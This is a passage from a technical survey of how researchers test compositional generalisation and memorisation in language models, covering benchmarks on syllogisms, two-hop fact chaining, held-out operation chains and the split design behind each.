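The result for six skills depends much less on the estimated size of GPT-4's training corpus than the result for five. The real corpus is secret. If it were ten times larger than estimated, the calculation would no longer guarantee that any of the successes with five skills were new, but at least 88% of those with six still would be. The assumption that skills occur independently is weaker than the size estimate, because Yu and colleagues checked it only for pairs of skills. Persuasive writing, for example, may combine several rhetorical devices far more often than chance would predict.

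A new combination of six skills may also require less combining than it seems. The text can have at most *k* − 1 sentences, so a model with six skills and five sentences only has to put two skills into one sentence and can give each of the other four its own. That pair may well be familiar even if the set of six is not. There is also no rule that determines the right answer, as there is for "no small dogs ran", so a grader has to judge whether the text is good enough. GPT-4 itself was the grader here, and the success rates count the best of three attempts. The argument is therefore better evidence that the combinations are new than that the model has learned rules for combining skills. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) adds fine-tuning to the same design, which lets the evaluator hold out skills as well.

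### Asking the model for the rule

Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, argue that "combination leakage" from pretraining has undermined the split, and they no longer use one. Instead, they show a model every example in a small dataset and ask it for a program that reproduces them all.

In their task, a string of four characters determines a 4 × 4 grid of dots and stars. Each character has two possible values and controls four cells of its own, so there are 16 strings. A program that has found the structure needs a table with eight entries, one for each value of each character. Each entry links one character to four cells, so the table has a size of 8 × (1 + 4) = 40. A program that merely lists the examples needs 16 × (4 + 16) = 320. Xu and colleagues take the size of the table, add 20 for every example the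 program gets wrong, and call the total *L*. The score is

$$C = 100 \cdot \frac{320 - L}{320 - 40}$$

with *L* kept between 40 and 320. A program with a table of size 100 and two errors has an *L* of 140 and scores 64.

| Model | Each character controls a row | A 2 × 2 block | A column | Four random cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 95.7 | 57.1 | 27.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.9 | 43.0 | 30.4 | 10.0 |
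| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.7 | 47.6 | 14.7 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The rule has the same logical structure in all four columns, and the 16 examples determine it each time. The models found it mainly when each character controlled a continuous stretch of the text. Even when each character controlled a row, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 89.8 to 26.5 if the characters weren't matched to the rows in order. The four models that Xu and colleagues checked wrote correct programs at least 98% of the time when told the rule, so poor programming doesn't explain the low scores. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

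A high score is direct evidence that a model has found a compact rule, but a low score is harder to interpret because a model may apply a rule that it doesn't write down. When Xu and colleagues showed models eight of the examples and asked for the output on an unseen string, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 87% of the time on blocks, though its programs for them scored only 1.9. Across models, the two measures did not correlate significantly. The method also depends on hand-written heuristics for turning a program into a table, which limits it to simple tasks for now.

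### Altered puzzles

Another way to detect memorisation is to change a problem slightly and see whether the model can still solve it. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* with knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is who from their statements. A program generates the puzzles, replaces one statement or part of one so that the solution changes, and computes the new solution. It can also keep the logic and change only the names or the order of the statements.

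The memorisation score is the share of puzzles that a model solves in the original form but not consistently after the change:

$$\text{LiMem} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{consistency}) = \frac{\text{solved} - \text{solved consistently}}{\text{all puzzles}}$$

A model that solves 90 of 100 puzzles, but only 54 of those after the change, scores 0.36. A model that solves none scores zero, so a low score suggests reasoning only if accuracy is high.

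After fine-tuning on puzzles with eight people, models scored around 0.5 on their training puzzles, and changes to the logic hurt them more than most changes to the wording. But they also learned to solve new puzzles. GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no reasoning steps, solved 52% of new ones, up from almost none. A model with a high memorisation score can evidently have learned a rule as well.

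The score can also be above zero without any memorisation. A model that gets a random fifth of all puzzles wrong, original or altered, scores 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Evaluators therefore need a baseline score on puzzles the model can't have seen. Xie and colleagues had this baseline in their test puzzles, and the fine-tuned models generally scored higher on the training puzzles. Swapping the roles so that knights lie raised Llama 3 8B's score to about 0.8, which probably reflects a strong tendency to treat knights as truthful more than a memory of particular puzzles.

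### Repeats and close variants

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, apply a similar idea to current models. Their benchmark has 544 questions that are easy for people, in 136 families. Each family has an original question and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same skill. Every model answers every question six times. If *c* of the six answers are right, the chance that four answers drawn from them are all right is

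$$\binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

This value is 1 for six right answers and 1/3 for five. The family score is the product of the values for its four questions, so one wrong answer out of 24 lowers it from 1 to 1/3.

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their family scores averaged 86%. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of questions correctly and had a family score of 92.4%. Across all 18 models, on average, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

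A model that lacked a rule should fail most of the questions in a family. But among the 12 best models, failure on one question only weakly predicted failure on the others, and most families with any errors had them on just one question. Kelly and colleagues infer that the models have the underlying ability but use it unreliably. That is plausible, but some variants may just be harder than others. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant and rarely missed the other three questions.

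Most of the wrong answers (73%) come from misperceived images and have little to do with rules. Another 8% show the clearest signs of recall, because the model answers a familiar version of the question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition has changed. These rates don't describe everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly.

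The family score also doesn't measure a generalisation gap, because Kelly and colleagues wrote all four questions in a family for the benchmark. None of them is the "seen" question, and the originals were about as hard as the variants. GPT-6.2 Astra's family score was 98.3% on mathematical and algorithmic questions. A model that reliable under rewording isn't depending on one memorised phrasing, but it could have learned the procedure from a few examples or from millions. Researchers could tell which only by controlling its training data.

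## Syllogisms and proofs in unseen forms

Logic suits controlled tests because an argument's validity depends only on its form. An evaluator can change the words, the number of premises or the way the rules combine, and still compute the right answer.

### What a syllogistic form is

A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, and each relates two classes with "all", "no", "some" or "some … not". Here is one:

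- All cats are mammals.
- No dogs are cats.
- Therefore, some mammals are not dogs.

With letters for the classes, the form is "All *b* are *a*; no *c* are *b*; therefore some *a* are not *c*". Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners*, call its premises AE2, where A stands for "all", E for "no" and 2 for the order of the letters. Each premise can be one of four kinds of statement, and the letters can be in four orders, so there are 64 pairs of premises. A conclusion follows from 27 of them. In earlier psychology experiments, people solved 90% of problems with the premises "All *b* are *a*; some *c* are *b*", but only 1% of AE2 problems.

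### New words and extra premises

Bertolazzi and colleagues fine-tuned two models, Pythia-1.4B and Llama 3 8B, on all 64 forms with nonsense words. They then tested them on real words, including valid arguments with false conclusions, such as one that no felines are cats. In a separate test with new nonsense words, they added premises by replacing "All *a* are *b*" with a chain such as "All *a* are *d*; all *d* are *b*". They also tested the models without fine-tuning, with and without five solved examples in the prompt. These are Llama's results:

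| Condition | Real words, nothing follows | Real words, true conclusion | Real words, false conclusion | 2 premises | 3 premises | 4 premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.8% | 70.7% | 52.6% | 44.6% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| Five examples of other forms | 1.9% | 67.5% | 63.0% | 39.3% | 40.5% | 38.0% |
| Five examples of the same form | 1.4% | 77.2% | 73.1% | 53.7% | 46.9% | 49.5% |
| Fine-tuned | 97.1% | 94.9% | 99.4% | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.4% |

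Without fine-tuning, Llama almost never answered "nothing follows", even after five examples with that answer. It seems to have picked conclusions whose quantifiers resembled those in the premises. This pattern, which psychologists call the atmosphere effect, predicts 83% of its wrong answers on these problems without examples. After fine-tuning, the pattern disappeared, and what Llama had learned from nonsense words carried over almost completely to real ones.

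Extra premises lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy by 14 points. But the model without fine-tuning or examples lost 13 points on the same problems, so longer chains may just be harder. The fine-tuned model's drop is therefore weak evidence that Llama had trouble with an unseen number of premises.

Pythia's results are less reliable. It scored 93% on real words after fine-tuning, but an answer counted as correct if any of its conclusions was right. Pythia contradicted itself in 74% of its answers, mostly by adding "nothing follows" to another conclusion. Llama contradicted itself in only 0.3%.

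### Unseen lengths

*Teaching Small Language Models to Learn Logic through Meta-Learning* (Bertolazzi, Vargas Guzmán and colleagues, 2025) tests much longer arguments. The model gets a list of statements and a conclusion, and has to pick out exactly the premises that prove the conclusion. For example, "No cats are tulips" follows from "All cats are felines", "All felines are animals", "All tulips are plants" and "No animals are plants". The length of this argument is three, the number of "all" statements. The dataset covers seven types of inference, with lengths of up to 19, and uses nonsense words throughout.

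All seven types occurred in training. In one experiment, the researchers held out the five longest lengths of each type, and in another the five shortest. They fine-tuned some Qwen 2.5 models the ordinary way, on single problems, and others with meta-learning, where each training problem came with three solved examples of the same type, much as in Lake and Baroni's later training on SCAN.

The models trained on all lengths provide the comparison that a generalisation gap needs:

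| Model and training | Test lengths | Trained on all lengths | Test lengths held out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, meta-learning | longest | 97.7% | 90.0% | 7.7 points |
| Qwen 7B, ordinary | longest | 94.1% | 80.8% | 13.4 points |
| Qwen 7B, meta-learning | shortest | 98.3% | 76.2% | 22.0 points |
| Qwen 7B, ordinary | shortest | 97.3% | 71.1% | 26.2 points |
| Qwen 1.5B, meta-learning | shortest | 94.3% | 70.9% | 23.3 points |
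| Qwen 1.5B, ordinary | shortest | 91.4% | 56.7% | 34.8 points |

Short arguments are slightly easier than long ones for models that have trained on them but much harder for models that haven't, so difficulty can't explain the drop. The smaller training sets may account for part of it. The errors show that the models kept to familiar lengths. On unseen long arguments, more than 80% of the 7B models' errors left out a necessary premise. On unseen short ones, 28% to 43% of the errors contained a full proof plus unnecessary premises.

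The 7B model's accuracy on long arguments rose from 90.0% to 96.8% when the three examples in the prompt had the lengths left out of training. This is almost as good as training on all lengths, so the model could evidently build long proofs and mainly needed a hint about their length. On short arguments, the same change raised accuracy only to 83.4%. These higher scores aren't results on a true hold-out, because the prompt includes examples of the missing lengths.

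With the same examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, GPT-4o scored 39.8% and o3-mini scored 88.5% on the full range of lengths, though both models are now old.

### Validity and plausibility in 2026

SemEval is an annual series of contests for language-processing systems. Its 2026 Task 11 tested whether systems could judge an argument's validity separately from its plausibility. In one training problem, the conclusion that every canine is a mammal is true but doesn't follow from the premises. The contest measured accuracy and the content effect, which is the average difference in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments and between plausible and implausible ones. A system that judges only an argument's form should have a content effect near zero.

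Fu, He and colleagues (2026) scored perfectly on the main English task with a program that translates each argument into its form and looks it up in a table of 24 valid forms. The test has the same types of syllogism as the training set, so a system can solve it by storing every form, much like the simple learner that Geiger and colleagues used to define fairness.

In *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 4B with and without a theorem prover. On validation problems, the model scored 84.2% when it judged the arguments directly, with a content effect of 14.7 points. When it translated the arguments into logical formulas for the prover to judge, accuracy rose to 95.8% and the content effect fell to 2.3 points. When Qwen judged the formulas itself, it scored only 79.2%, with a content effect of 20.2 points. The formulas still contained meaningful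 names such as "electronicdevice", so the formal notation didn't hide the content.

Other teams tried to remove the bias through training or preprocessing. In *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder on rule-generated syllogisms and penalised it for relying on plausibility. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) first reduced each argument to its structure.

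Small content effects in this contest mean little, because the main test has only 191 problems, or about 48 in each combination of validity and plausibility. Kartáč and colleagues show that a model with no bias and accuracy *a* should still have a measured content effect of about

$$200\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{\pi N}}$$

points, where *N* is the number of problems per combination. For a model with 98% accuracy, this is 2.3 points, enough to cut the contest's combined score from 98 to about 45. Only four submissions had a content effect too large to be explained by chance. Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026), in *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, report 93.2% accuracy and a content effect of 9.6 points for a fine-tuned Flan-T5-large, where the formula predicts about 4.

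*A Syllogistic Probe* (Zang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on the same 24 forms without training them. Traditional logic accepts all 24 as valid, but modern logic accepts only 15 because it doesn't assume that the classes have members. The cats example is one of the other nine, since its conclusion might be false if there were no cats. GPT-5 followed modern logic on every problem, in English and Chinese. Gemini 3 Pro switched between the two standards in English, depending on whether the subject class had members.

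The scores for traditional logic are harder to interpret because all 24 forms are valid by that standard. A model that always answers "valid" would score 100% by the traditional standard and 62.5% by the modern one, and the smallest Qwen3 model got these same scores in English. GPT-5 accepted 15 forms and rejected nine, so its result can't come from always giving the same answer.

### Leaving out a form

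None of these studies withholds a syllogistic form from training:

| Study | Forms in the test | What the training data lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Bertolazzi and colleagues, 2024 | all in training | real words; more than two premises |
| Bertolazzi and colleagues, 2025 | all in training | the test's lists of statements; in some experiments, its lengths |
| SemEval Task 11 | all in training | no particular combination |
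| Zang and colleagues | 24 textbook forms | unknown, since there was no controlled training |

The first two hold out words and lengths from training. Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave the training and test sets in *Are you Talking Logic to Me?* similar shares of each category of argument, so that test is also in-distribution.

Testing a model on a form left out of its training could still be fair. AE2 ("All *b* are *a*; no *c* are *b*") is equivalent to AE4 ("All *b* are *a*; no *b* are *c*"), because "No dogs are cats" means the same as "No cats are dogs". A model trained on AE4 could solve AE2 if it had learned from other forms that "no" statements can be reversed. The evaluator would have to check that the remaining forms show this, and use a model that hasn't learned syllogisms from textbooks.

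Saparov and colleagues' 2023 proof benchmark, PrOntoQA-OOD, leaves some deduction rules out of the prompt's examples. According to Bertolazzi and colleagues, models that wrote out their steps could apply the missing rules but failed on longer proofs. Their success with missing rules is weak evidence that they learned new ones, because a rule missing from the prompt may be common in pretraining text.

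### Two samples of the same logic problems

A model can also fail when training includes every combination. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, trained BERT on problems that give facts about a person, such as "Alice is smart", and rules such as "If smart and cautious, sad". The model has to decide whether the facts and rules prove a statement such as "Alice is sad". The adjectives have no meaning beyond the rules, and the proofs need up to six steps.

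Two methods generate the problems. The "rules first" method picks facts and rules at random and then computes the answers. The "answers first" method decides which statements are true and then picks facts and rules that fit. Either method can produce every problem in the space.

| Training problems | Test problems | 1 step | 3 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | rules first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 95.5% |
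| Rules first | answers first | 99.8% | 96.0% | 57.3% |
| Rules first, balanced for number of rules | answers first | 99.6% | 97.6% | 68.1% |
| Answers first | answers first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | rules first | 66.9% | 54.2% | 69.2% |

Lack of capacity can't explain these failures, because Zhang and colleagues set BERT's parameters by hand so that it solved every problem of up to ten steps. Training on both kinds of problem together didn't fix the failures. The resulting model scored 95.6% on new six-step problems from the mixture, but 55.2% when a small change to the "answers first" method gave the problems more alternative proofs.

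One cause was the number of rules. Adding a rule can make a statement provable but never unprovable, so problems with more rules are more often true. In the "rules first" data, 50% of problems with 38 rules were true, compared with 93% of those with 80, so a model can often guess the answer by counting rules. Zhang and colleagues balanced the labels for each number of rules up to 80, which raised accuracy on six-step "answers first" problems by 11 points. The model still scored 31 points below the model trained on such problems, so counting rules explains only part of the failure.

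Other features also predict the answer, including the number of facts and the average number of conditions per rule. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing them all is infeasible. If a share *p* of the problems with some property have the same answer, balancing them requires generating at least

$$\frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

times as many problems as the final dataset needs. Among problems with 15 facts, 90.8% are true, which makes the factor about 5. It rises to 20 for those that also have a certain average rule length, and to 56 for those that have exactly 58 rules as well.

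An evaluator could balance these three features exactly, and more easily, by using each set of facts and rules twice, once with a provable statement and once with an unprovable one. This works because none of the three depends on the statement to be proved. Features that do depend on it, such as how many rules lead to the statement, would still need separate checks.

### New words under negation

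*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, whose split by the replaced word appeared earlier, introduced a dataset called MoNLI. It has 1,476 problems without negation, in which "holding flowers" entails "holding plants", and 1,202 with "not", in which the entailment runs the other way. The models first trained on SNLI. They then trained on negated problems with some words and took a test on negated problems with other words:

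| Model | No negation, before | Negation, before | Negation with unseen words, after | SNLI, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 94.4% | 2.2% | 90.0% | 90.8%, 90.5% |
| ESIM (a recurrent network) | 86.6% | 39.4% | 96.2% | 87.9%, 56.9% |
| CBOW (averages the words) | 64.6% | 22.9% | 95.5% | 78.9%, 65.9% |

BERT's score of 2.2% means that it almost always ignored "not". SNLI has only 38 problems with negation in both sentences, so BERT had few examples from which to learn how negation changes the answer. After fine-tuning, it could apply negation to words it had never seen negated in the NLI training data. It depended on pretraining for the meanings of those words, and a BERT without pretraining scored only 62.3%.

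Success on this test is weaker evidence than it looks, because every problem in the fine-tuning data contains "not". A model could learn to reverse its answers whether or not a sentence is negated. ESIM and CBOW may have done something like this, since their accuracy on SNLI fell sharply. BERT's accuracy on SNLI hardly changed, but testing it again on the MoNLI problems without negation would be a more direct check.

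The researchers therefore also examined BERT's internal states. If BERT computes how the two words are related and then reverses the result for "not", some internal state should represent the relation. To test this, they copied the state for the replaced word from one problem into BERT's processing of another. The answer should flip if the two word pairs were related in opposite ways, such as "pugs → dogs" and "trees → elms", and stay the same if they were related in the same way.

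They tried about seven million pairs of problems at one promising location. The largest group they found in which every exchange had the predicted effect contained 98 problems, and three smaller groups contained 63, 47 and 37. If the exchanges had random effects, even one group of more than 20 would be extremely unlikely. This is better evidence of a rule than accuracy alone, but the 98 problems are under 4% of the dataset and involve only 13 of its 69 more specific words. A search over other locations might find larger groups.

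### When the rule for combining is missing

In *SETI*, Fu and Frank (2023) combined two kinds of inference. The first depends on a verb. For example, "He realizes that a boy is jumping" entails that a boy is jumping, but "He hopes that a boy is jumping" does not. The second changes the embedded sentence. "A boy is jumping" entails "A kid is jumping", but "A woman is smiling" doesn't entail "A man is smiling". The combined inference holds only if both steps hold.

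In their harder split, training and test contain these combinations:

| | Inner step holds (boy → kid) | Inner step fails (woman → man) |
|---|---|---|
| realizes | train: entailment | test: no entailment |
| hopes | test: no entailment | train: no entailment |

All six models, including BERT, RoBERTa and T5, scored about 50% on the test. When Fu and Frank split the same problems at random, the models scored above 80%, so the combinations were learnable.

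The split is unfair because the verb and the inner step always agree in training. A model could use only the verb, use only the inner step, or require just one of them to hold, and still get every training problem right. Using only the verb gives the wrong answer in the "realizes" test cell and the right one in the "hopes" cell, while using only the inner step does the reverse. If the two cells are similar in size, either shortcut scores about 50%, as the models did.

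Most models improved greatly after further training on two examples that illustrated the missing rules. In another split, which lacked one rule, a single example was often enough. Lake and Baroni's network had needed dozens of added "jump" commands, so Fu and Frank's models had probably failed mainly because their training data left out the rules they needed.

Their easier split also held out combinations. In training, verbs like "realize" occurred with single-word changes, and verbs like "hope" with changes between active and passive. The test swapped these pairings, but training included all four combinations of outcomes for the two steps. Models did about as well on this test as on a random split.

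### Why some tests succeed and others fail

| Test | Missing from training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B on syllogisms | real words | 95–99% |
| BERT on MoNLI | some words under "not" | 90% |
| Six models on SETI, easier split | pairings of verbs and inner changes | about the same as on a random split |
| Six models on SETI, harder split | two of the four rules for combining | about 50% |
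| Qwen 2.5 7B with meta-learning | the shortest lengths | 76%, against 98% when trained on all lengths |
| BERT on six-step proofs | nothing; a different sampling method | 57%, against 99% when trained on that sample |

In the first three tests, the training data showed how the rule works, and the model only had to apply it to different words or sentence changes. Pretraining may have helped with all three, since the models already knew the words. In the harder SETI split, the training data did not settle what the rule was.

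The last two tests show that data can contain enough information and still have a misleading pattern. The rule for picking premises is the same at every length, but a model trained only on long arguments can also learn to select many premises. In the proof problems, counting the rules often gave the right answer in one sample but was less reliable in the other.

Models therefore do not always fail on held-out combinations, and they can also fail without them. The models did well on the combinations held out in the easier SETI split, while BERT failed on proof problems from a space that its training data could cover completely. Before training a model, an evaluator can look for simpler rules that fit the training data and calculate how each would score on the test. For the harder SETI split, this calculation gives 50%, which is what all six models scored.

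## Chains of known steps in new orders

To give the birth year of Barack's wife, a model has to combine two facts: Barack's wife is Michelle, and Michelle was born in 1964. Researchers call a question like this a two-hop question. Michelle is the bridge, the end of the first fact and the start of the second. Chaining works the same way for any two facts linked by a bridge, so an evaluator can teach a model many single facts, train it on two-hop questions that use only some of them, and test whether it can chain the rest.

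### Facts that never appear in a two-hop question

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, set up the split that later studies adopted. They invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations and gave each entity 20 random facts, 40,000 in all. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch to answer without writing any steps. Its training data included every fact, but its two-hop training questions used only 95% of them.

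| Test | Where the two facts occur in training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New pairings | alone, and in other two-hop questions | nearly 100% |
| Held-out facts | alone only | 0% |

The model had fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but until then it had never got more than 9.2% of the new pairings right. Its accuracy on them became almost perfect only after about 50 times as much training. This delayed jump is known as grokking, and early stopping would have hidden it. Accuracy on held-out facts did not improve even after two million steps.

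The jump came sooner when training included more two-hop questions per fact, but adding more entities made no difference. With 18 questions per fact, the model reached 96.7% on new pairings before it had fitted the training data. However, each fact can start only about 19 such questions, so this training set contained about 95% of them. The main experiment used 7.2 per fact, or about 38%.

Wang and colleagues attribute the late success to the amount the network has to store. Memorising everything in the main experiment takes over 310,000 entries, while chaining facts takes at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000 entries. Training penalised large weights, which in the long run favours the solution that stores less, and a stronger penalty did make the jump happen earlier.

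### Why the second fact has to be stored twice

The two copies also explain the failure on held-out facts. To find out how the network chained facts, Wang and colleagues translated its internal states into words and swapped states between similar questions. The lower layers, up to the fifth, looked up the first fact to produce the bridge. The upper layers then used the bridge and the second relation to look up the second fact.

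While a transformer computes a single answer, information moves only from lower layers to upper ones, so the upper layers can't look up facts stored in the lower ones. They need their own copy of a fact, which they learn only if that fact was the second step of some training question. The held-out facts were never second steps in training, so on these questions the network found the right bridge but had no copy of the next fact in its upper layers.

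The simple learner that Geiger and colleagues use to define fairness would fail in the same way, because it keeps a separate table for each step. The split is therefore fair only for a learner that uses one store of facts for both steps. When Wang and colleagues made the upper four layers share weights with the lower four, the network learned to chain held-out facts, though much more slowly than it learned new pairings.

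An ordinary transformer could compare two entities, for instance by age, without such help. Wang and colleagues left 10% of the facts out of all training comparisons, and after long training the network could still make comparisons that used them. It looked up both ages in parallel in its lower layers, so it needed only one stored copy of each fact. Two splits of the same design can therefore give opposite results, depending on whether the task requires looking up facts in sequence.

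### Whether the long training pays off

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, repeated the two-hop experiment with a transformer that shares weights between layers. They used the same numbers of entities, relations and held-out facts, and 18 two-hop questions per fact. The model fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps. It began to find the right bridges for held-out facts over the next 200,000 steps, but its answers became reliable only after a million steps.

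He and colleagues then added training questions that paired each held-out fact with an ordinary one, in both the first and the second position. Within 300,000 steps, the model was answering through the bridge, as the model trained for much longer had done. They conclude that long training is worthwhile mainly when two-hop examples are scarce. That is reasonable advice for developers, but evaluators should note that the added questions change the test, because the formerly held-out facts now appear in two-hop training questions and only their pairings are new.

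High accuracy also didn't guarantee that a model was chaining facts. When the added questions used held-out facts only in the second position, accuracy still rose late and sharply, but the model's middle layers didn't contain the bridge.

To test transfer, He and colleagues fine-tuned the trained models on 2,000 new facts. A model that had learned to chain through the bridge could use a new fact as the first step of a question right away. When the new fact was the second step, the model found the bridge but not the answer. Shared weights should let the model use one store of facts for both steps, so this is good evidence that it hadn't learned a general rule for chaining. To use new facts in the second step, it needed either another long period of training or many more two-hop questions about those facts. He and colleagues tested only one type of architecture and a few ways of adding questions.

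Large pretrained models show a similar pattern. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on fictional facts. Without writing out the intermediate steps, the models couldn't chain two fictional facts, but they could sometimes chain a fictional fact with a real one. Pretraining text probably uses real facts in many positions, which would give a model the copies it needs to chain them.

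Models have also become better at chaining real facts. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Without written steps, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions correctly, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4. Gemini's scores were 46% and 18% without the filler text, a count from 1 to 300, that followed each question. Greenblatt couldn't switch off Gemini's reasoning directly, so there is a small chance that some answers involved hidden steps. He chose questions that would be hard to answer by recall, but did not control which facts appeared together in the models' pretraining data.

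### Writing the steps out

Chain of thought removes the need for a second copy. Once a model has written "Michelle", the name is part of its input, and the model can look up her birth year in its lower layers like any other single fact. Balesni and colleagues' fine-tuned models did well on fictional two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) reports that transformers trained on written steps generalise on compositional data that earlier studies had found difficult for them. In Chang and colleagues' lookup tasks, the amount of data needed with written steps grew at nearly the same rate for two, three and five steps.

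The most direct test of a missing combination with written steps comes from Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. Their benchmark, Atom-Task, applies a list of operations to a sequence of Greek letters:

- Reverse puts the sequence in the opposite order.
- Substitute swaps α with β, γ with δ, and ε with ω.
- Duplicate writes each letter twice.
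- Deduplicate removes consecutive repeats.
- Rotate moves the first letter to the end.

For example, applying Reverse, Substitute and Rotate in that order turns αβγ into γβα, then δαβ, then αβδ. At each step, the model writes the current sequence, the result and the remaining operations.

Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 4,000 single operations, 600 three-step chains and 400 five-step chains. They left one operation out of all the chains, so that the model saw it only alone, and repeated this for each of the five operations. The test chains had up to nine steps, so the experiment tests productivity as well as new combinations. The table gives mean accuracy over three runs:

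| Operation missing from training chains | 5 steps, answer only | 5 steps, written out | 9 steps, written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 30.3% | 97.1% | 87.1% |
| Rotate | 35.6% | 91.9% | 80.1% |
| Deduplicate | 16.9% | 93.3% | 76.7% |
| Substitute | 21.4% | 90.7% | 70.7% |
| Duplicate | 17.2% | 84.8% | 66.7% |

Some test chains may not contain the missing operation, Duplicate. If the test uses all five operations equally often, about half of the three-step chains lack it, but only 13% of the nine-step chains do. Even if the model solved all of that 13%, it must also have solved at least 61% of the nine-step chains that contain Duplicate, so its success can't come only from familiar operations.

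Without written steps, the model trained with no Reverse in its chains got 5.5% of the nine-step problems right. The missing operation wasn't the main difficulty, since models trained on chains with all five operations also scored only 5% to 6% when they answered directly. With written steps, a model trained on three- and five-step chains of all five operations reached 90.4% on nine steps. That is 14 points above the average in the last column, but the gap is only a rough estimate of how much the missing operation lowered accuracy, because the two training sets also differ in size and in their mix of lengths.

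### A bound on the error of a chain

Liang and colleagues also proved a limit on how fast errors add up. Let *R*<sub>i</sub> be the model's average loss on step *i* when it starts from the correct intermediate result, *T* the number of steps, *k* the number of tokens per step, and *B* the largest loss possible on one token. Then

$$R_{chain} \le \frac{Bk}{\log 2}\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_i$$

The loss on the final answer is at most a constant times the sum of the losses on the separate steps. The proof uses the first mistake in a chain. Every intermediate result before that mistake is correct, so the mistake counts as an error on a correct input. For example, if each of nine steps fails on 2% of correct inputs, at most 18% of chains contain an error. The constant is always more than 2*k*, so the bound is too loose to predict an actual score.

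The bound requires no training examples of whole chains, but it depends on the inputs to each step. A low training loss on Reverse is useful only if Reverse gets similar inputs in the middle of a chain. A second version of the bound allows for different inputs by adding a penalty for each step, which grows with the difference between the step's inputs in training and in the chain.

Atom-Task's test inputs differ somewhat from its training inputs. A model that has seen Reverse only on its own has never applied it with other operations left on the list, and no training chain starts with nine operations. Models trained only on single operations had never seen a list with more than one. They scored 91.8% on three-step chains with written steps but only 22.3% on nine-step chains. Differences in the sequences may also explain why leaving out Duplicate did the most harm. None of the other operations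 makes a sequence longer, so without Duplicate the model had less practice with long sequences inside chains.

Each written step also has to contain everything needed for the next one. When Liang and colleagues removed the current input and the list of remaining operations from the steps, average accuracy on seven-step chains fell from 85.4% to 67.6%.

Qwen3-4B's pretraining data probably included reversed lists and multi-step instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that the model learned to chain operations from Liang and colleagues' data. The researchers also trained models on school mathematics, where Qwen2.5-3B scored 79.2% after training on worked solutions and 19.4% after training on answers alone. That result supports the value of written steps, but the mathematics training didn't hold out any particular combination.

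### The "mirage" study

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, came to a much more pessimistic conclusion from a similar task. Their operation F1 moves every letter 13 places through the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. With F1 followed by F2, APPL becomes NCCY and then CCYN. The models write out the intermediate string and the operation still to do. Zhao and colleagues trained small models from scratch on these problems, which rules out pretraining exposure:

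| Training | Test | Steps right | Answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 F2, F2 F1 and F2 F2 | F1 F1 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1 F1, F1 F2 and F2 F1 | F2 F2 | 100% | 0.01% |
| F1 F2 only | F2 F1 | 0% | 100% |
| F2 F1 only | F1 F2 | 0% | 100% |

In the last two rows, the models still applied F1 and F2 in the order used in training. Their answers were right only because the two operations give the same result in either order. When Zhao and colleagues replaced F1 with an operation that reverses the string, the order changed the result, and models trained on one order got no answers right on the other.

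The first two rows are the real test of a held-out combination. The split is fair even for a learner with a separate table for each step, because both operations appear in both positions in training. But it allows a shortcut. In the first row, F2 is the only operation that follows F1 in training, so a model can apply F2 without reading the second instruction.

According to Zhao and colleagues, the models seem to have copied the most similar sequence from training, and the rare correct answers were coincidences. F1 F2 and F1 F1 give the same result on ANAN, for example. Only 26 of the 456,976 four-letter strings have this property, or 0.006%, which rounds to the reported 0.01%.

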